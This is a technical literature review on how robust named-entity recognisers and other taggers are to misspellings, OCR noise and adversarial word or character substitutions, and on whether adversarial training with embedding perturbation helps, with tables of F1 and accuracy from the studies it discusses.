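In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) trained BiLSTM-CRF entity recognisers on clean sentences together with copies containing random character errors. To make each copy, they put an empty symbol before and after every character, drew a replacement for each symbol from a table of probabilities, and then removed the remaining empty symbols. Replacing an empty symbol with a character inserts that character, and replacing a character with an empty symbol deletes it.

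They compared two training objectives, where $\tilde x$ is the misspelt copy and $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments:

$$L_{\text{augm}} = L(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta; \tilde x, y), \qquad L_{\text{stabil}} = L(\theta; x, y) + \lambda \sum_i \text{KL}\left(p_i(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_i(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\right)$$

The first has the same form as AT, and the second is close to per-token virtual adversarial training. Both use a misspelt sentence instead of the shifted vectors.

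During training, insertions, deletions and substitutions were equally likely. For testing, Namysl and colleagues used two collections of misspellings, and error rates measured on the output of a real optical character recognition (OCR) program. The table gives F1 on English CoNLL-2003 with ordinary training and with the first objective.

| Word vectors | Unaltered text | OCR errors | Misspellings, first collection | Misspellings, second collection |
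|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR and GloVe | 92.05 → 92.56 | 76.44 → 84.79 | 75.09 → 83.57 | 87.57 → 90.50 |
| ELMo | 92.16 → 91.85 | 72.90 → 84.09 | 70.99 → 82.33 | 88.59 → 89.50 |
| BERT | 90.91 → 90.84 | 68.23 → 79.34 | 65.65 → 75.44 | 85.07 → 86.21 |
| GloVe and characters | 90.26 → 90.83 | 71.15 → 81.09 | 70.91 → 79.47 | 87.14 → 88.82 |

Accuracy on clean text was a poor guide to robustness. BERT scored higher than GloVe on clean text but lower on all three kinds of noisy text.

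Training on misspelt copies closed 34% to 41% of the gap to a perfect score on text with OCR errors. Scores on clean text changed by less than 0.6 points. The second objective usually did slightly worse on noisy text.

The training also protected against errors unlike those it used. In another experiment with FLAIR, a recogniser trained with the OCR program's own error rates did at most slightly better than one trained with the simple random errors. Running a spelling checker first did not help, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered text.

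Namysl and colleagues did not test embedding perturbation. They mention the work of Miyato, Yasunaga, Bekoulis and their colleagues, but explain that they have no good intuition for how shifting a vector changes the meaning of the text.

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, studied changes that people often make on purpose, such as writing *!d10t* for *idiot*. Their program replaces each character, with a set probability, by one that looks similar. When it changed 40% of the characters, three part-of-speech taggers fell below 60% of their scores on clean text, and a chunker did even worse. People restoring the original sentences still got at least 93% of the characters right when the program had changed 80% of them. The program chooses replacements at random, so this experiment too measures average accuracy under noise.

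Eger and colleagues tested a defence called adversarial training that changes the training text and does not perturb vectors. They trained on text in which 20% of the characters had been replaced with similar-looking ones. When half the test characters were changed, this raised the tagger's score by about 12% of its clean score and the chunker's by about 17%. Training on random replacements also helped, but less. Character vectors computed from pictures of the characters helped neither system on their own, but combining them with adversarial training raised the tagger's gain to about 20%. Even with both defences, the chunker stayed below 60% of its clean score when 90% of the characters were changed.

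### Attacks on entity recognisers

An attack on a tagger has to keep track of the correct labels. In *SeqAttack*, Simoncini and Spanakis (2021) adapted attacks on text classifiers for use against a BERT model fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003. Their word-level attacks cannot replace a name or introduce a new one, and any word they insert gets the label O. An attack succeeds if the model mislabels at least one entity in the sentence.

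The word-substitution attack BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of 256 test sentences. An attack that changes a few characters succeeded on 78% of sentences when it could alter names, but on only 27% when it could not. The recogniser therefore seems to depend heavily on how names are spelt.

As a defence, Simoncini and Spanakis attacked the training sentences of a recogniser trained on only 5,000 sentences, then retrained it with the altered sentences that had caused errors added. Adding 2,000 sentences with character errors raised its F1 under the character attack from 51% to 79%, while F1 on unaltered text stayed at 90%. But the attack still caused at least one error in 82% of sentences, compared with 89% before. Adding 1,000 sentences from BERT-Attack lowered that attack's success rate from 20% to 12%.

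They did not test embedding perturbation either. They knew of only two earlier papers on attacks or adversarial training for entity recognition. Only one of these, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, perturbed embeddings, and it did so to reduce overfitting.

In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) replaced words around an entity with synonyms, starting with the words that mattered most to its label. On CoNLL-2003, this made BERT mislabel 36% of the entities it had originally got right, and mislabel part of another 51%. One replacement was enough in over 75% of cases, and the replaced word was often a verb next to the name. Rare synonyms, such as *salubrious* for *healthy*, were especially harmful. In a separate comparison, the attack's success rate fell from 37.3% to 9.5% when it no longer ranked words by importance, which shows that arbitrary changes do much less harm than a deliberate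 attack.

Replacing the entity itself was far more effective. The attack tried up to 50 other names of the same type for each entity and succeeded if BERT mislabelled any of them, which happened for 97.5% of entities. BERT's error rate on new names could be much lower, since a recogniser that mislabelled 7% of names, independently of each other, would fail on at least one of 50 about 97% of the time. On three of the four datasets, the successful replacements were significantly rarer in the training data than the originals, so this attack partly measures accuracy on rare and unseen words. Dirkson and colleagues did not test any defence.

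*RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) instead used a fixed test set, with one replacement for each name. It altered the OntoNotes test sentences by replacing names with others of the same narrow class, such as *Beijing* with *Bari*, and by using BERT to replace context words. The table gives F1 scores.

| Recogniser | Unaltered text | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
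| BERT with CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa with CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| The same, trained on names with random letters | 92.6 | 66.3 | 86.4 | 60.0 |

New names lowered the recognisers' performance much more than new contexts did. The drop is probably larger than it would be for ordinary unfamiliar names, because for most entity types Lin and colleagues kept only names that the recognisers had mislabelled when given the name alone.

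The two kinds of substitution also affected mostly different entities. Of the entities that RoBERTa mislabelled after either kind, it mislabelled only 4% after both. Resistance to one kind of word substitution may be a poor predictor of resistance to another.

Lin and colleagues tried three defences, all of which altered the training text. The best replaced the letters of each name with random letters, which raised the score on new names by 2.9 points but lowered it on new contexts by 0.8. They did not test embedding perturbation.

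Training on altered text is the usual defence elsewhere too. In *SHARP*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022) searched for fluent sentences that keep the original meaning but fool part-of-speech taggers and dependency parsers, and found that training on them improved robustness. In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues say that existing defences for entity recognisers rely on training with altered text, which often loses its original meaning.

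Few studies have directly tested taggers trained with embedding perturbation on altered text, so the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim that this training makes them robust to such changes. In the closest direct test, Huang and colleagues found that embedding perturbation hardly helped semantic parsers with altered questions, except on one dataset.

### Tests on newer models

Larger models still have this problem. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, fine-tuned nine language models for entity recognition on Wikipedia text and added typical keyboard errors to about a tenth of the test words. The table gives average F1 for five of the models, across four languages for Falcon, three for BLOOM and five for the others.

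| Model | Parameters | Unaltered text | With typing errors | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.2 billion | 90.17 | 86.29 | 4.3% |
| XLM-R | 0.3 billion | 88.23 | 84.80 | 3.9% |
| mT5 | 13 billion | 45.20 | 43.26 | 4.3% |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 50.67 | 45.98 | 9.3% |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 58.11 | 49.79 | 14.3% |

The paper concludes that the largest mT5 model is the most robust across its three tasks. In entity recognition, this model's score fell by the fewest points, but it started much lower, and its proportional drop was no smaller than mBERT's.

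Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues also trained BLOOM on misspelt text, but did not test embedding perturbation. In English, the F1 gap between clean and misspelt text shrank from 6.1 to 3.4 points, mostly because F1 on clean text fell by 2.2 points. F1 on misspelt text rose by only 0.5 points. Their training data contained no clean copies, which may be why their result is worse than Namysl and colleagues'.

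*Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, to extract names, occupations and addresses from historical directories. OCR errors lowered overall accuracy only slightly. Gemini recognised people's names almost as well with the errors as without them, but it was significantly worse at occupations and addresses. Newer models have since replaced both, and the task was to fill in a table, not to label every token.

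*On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (October 2026) compares small language models with GLiNER, a family of compact encoders for entity recognition. On CoNLL-2003, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 75.3 and the largest GLiNER model scored 73.9, a difference well within the margin of error. On WNUT, which has noisy text and unfamiliar names, the GLiNER model scored 59.9 and the Qwen3 model 50.6. Accuracy on clean text again did not predict accuracy on difficult text, but WNUT combines noise with new names, so the result doesn't show which caused the difference.

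### The case for larger perturbations

The best evidence against scepticism about embedding perturbation comes from Li and colleagues' text classification experiments. Removing FreeLB's limit on perturbation length and taking more steps made BERT much more robust to TextFooler on news topics, though not to BERT-Attack. On IMDB film reviews, the changes helped against both attacks. The table gives accuracy.

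| Training | Unaltered text | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB without the limit, more steps | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

This defence had the highest accuracy under attack of the eleven compared, and its clean accuracy did not fall. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words in a review, so accuracy would probably be lower against an unrestricted attacker.

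When the perturbation's size has no limit, the number of steps controls how large it gets. On news topic classification, clean accuracy was best with 5 steps, while accuracy under attack was best with about 30 for FreeLB and 10 for ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). More steps than that lowered both kinds of accuracy. Researchers have chosen the perturbation size for taggers by clean accuracy, so it may be too small for robustness.

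Results look less favourable in a newer benchmark, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), which tested PGD, FreeLB and token-aware VAT on sentence classification, similarity, inference and commonsense questions. On short film-review excerpts, BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 6.6% with ordinary training and between 8.6% and 10.7% with the three methods. With some other models and datasets, the methods lowered accuracy under attack.

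Wang and Lin did not test large perturbations. They limited perturbation length to 1, but five steps of 0.03 from a starting length of about 0.05 cannot reach more than 0.2. Their results confirm that small perturbations give little protection and do not contradict the finding of Li and colleagues about large ones.

Another method can work much better than small perturbations. Dividing the model's output scores by 10 before the softmax during training raised accuracy in the same test to 41.6%. This added about 10% to RoBERTa's training time, whereas FreeLB multiplied it by 2.6.

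Large gains under attack can overstate robustness, because these attacks use the model's confidence to choose their next change. Wang and Lin cite earlier work showing that a badly calibrated model can appear robust because its probabilities hardly change when the text does. Li and colleagues observed something similar with a defence that combines predictions for many randomly altered copies of a text. With the same classifier, accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when the defence averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted their votes, which gave the attack much less information.

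### What carries over to tagging

A tagger could be trained with larger perturbations without changing the method, but these are more likely to make a word's label wrong than to change the topic of a whole text. For example, if the perturbations of *visited* in *Mark Watney visited Mars* are large enough to reach *joined*, the recogniser learns through adversarial training to label *Mars* as a location in *Mark Watney joined Mars*, where it is presumably the confectionery company.

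Even attacks designed for entity recognition may change a word's correct label. Dirkson and colleagues report that their attack replaced *Washington* with *Clinton* in *Washington administration*. They consider the two names close in meaning, but a reader could well take *Washington* for a place and *Clinton* for a person.

Adversarial training is most promising against synonym attacks on the words around a name. *Salubrious* and *healthy* both have the label O, and swapping them rarely changes the type of a nearby name. Most synonyms also preserve the label in many classification tasks, so larger perturbations of context words might help here too. The perturbations would still need to be small enough for the tagger to distinguish *visited* from *joined*, which can indicate different types of name.

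New names are a harder case because the vectors for *Beijing* and *Bari* may be far apart, and a region large enough to contain both could also contain the names of people and companies. Masking names or replacing their letters, as Lin and colleagues did, forces the recogniser to use context without relying on distances between vectors.

Misspellings pose a problem besides size, because BERT often splits a misspelt word into more pieces than the correct one, which adds vectors to the input. Perturbation only moves existing vectors, so it cannot reproduce such an error at any size. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that perturbed embeddings gave a character-level news classifier some protection, but their attack replaced characters one for one, so the number of vectors did not change.
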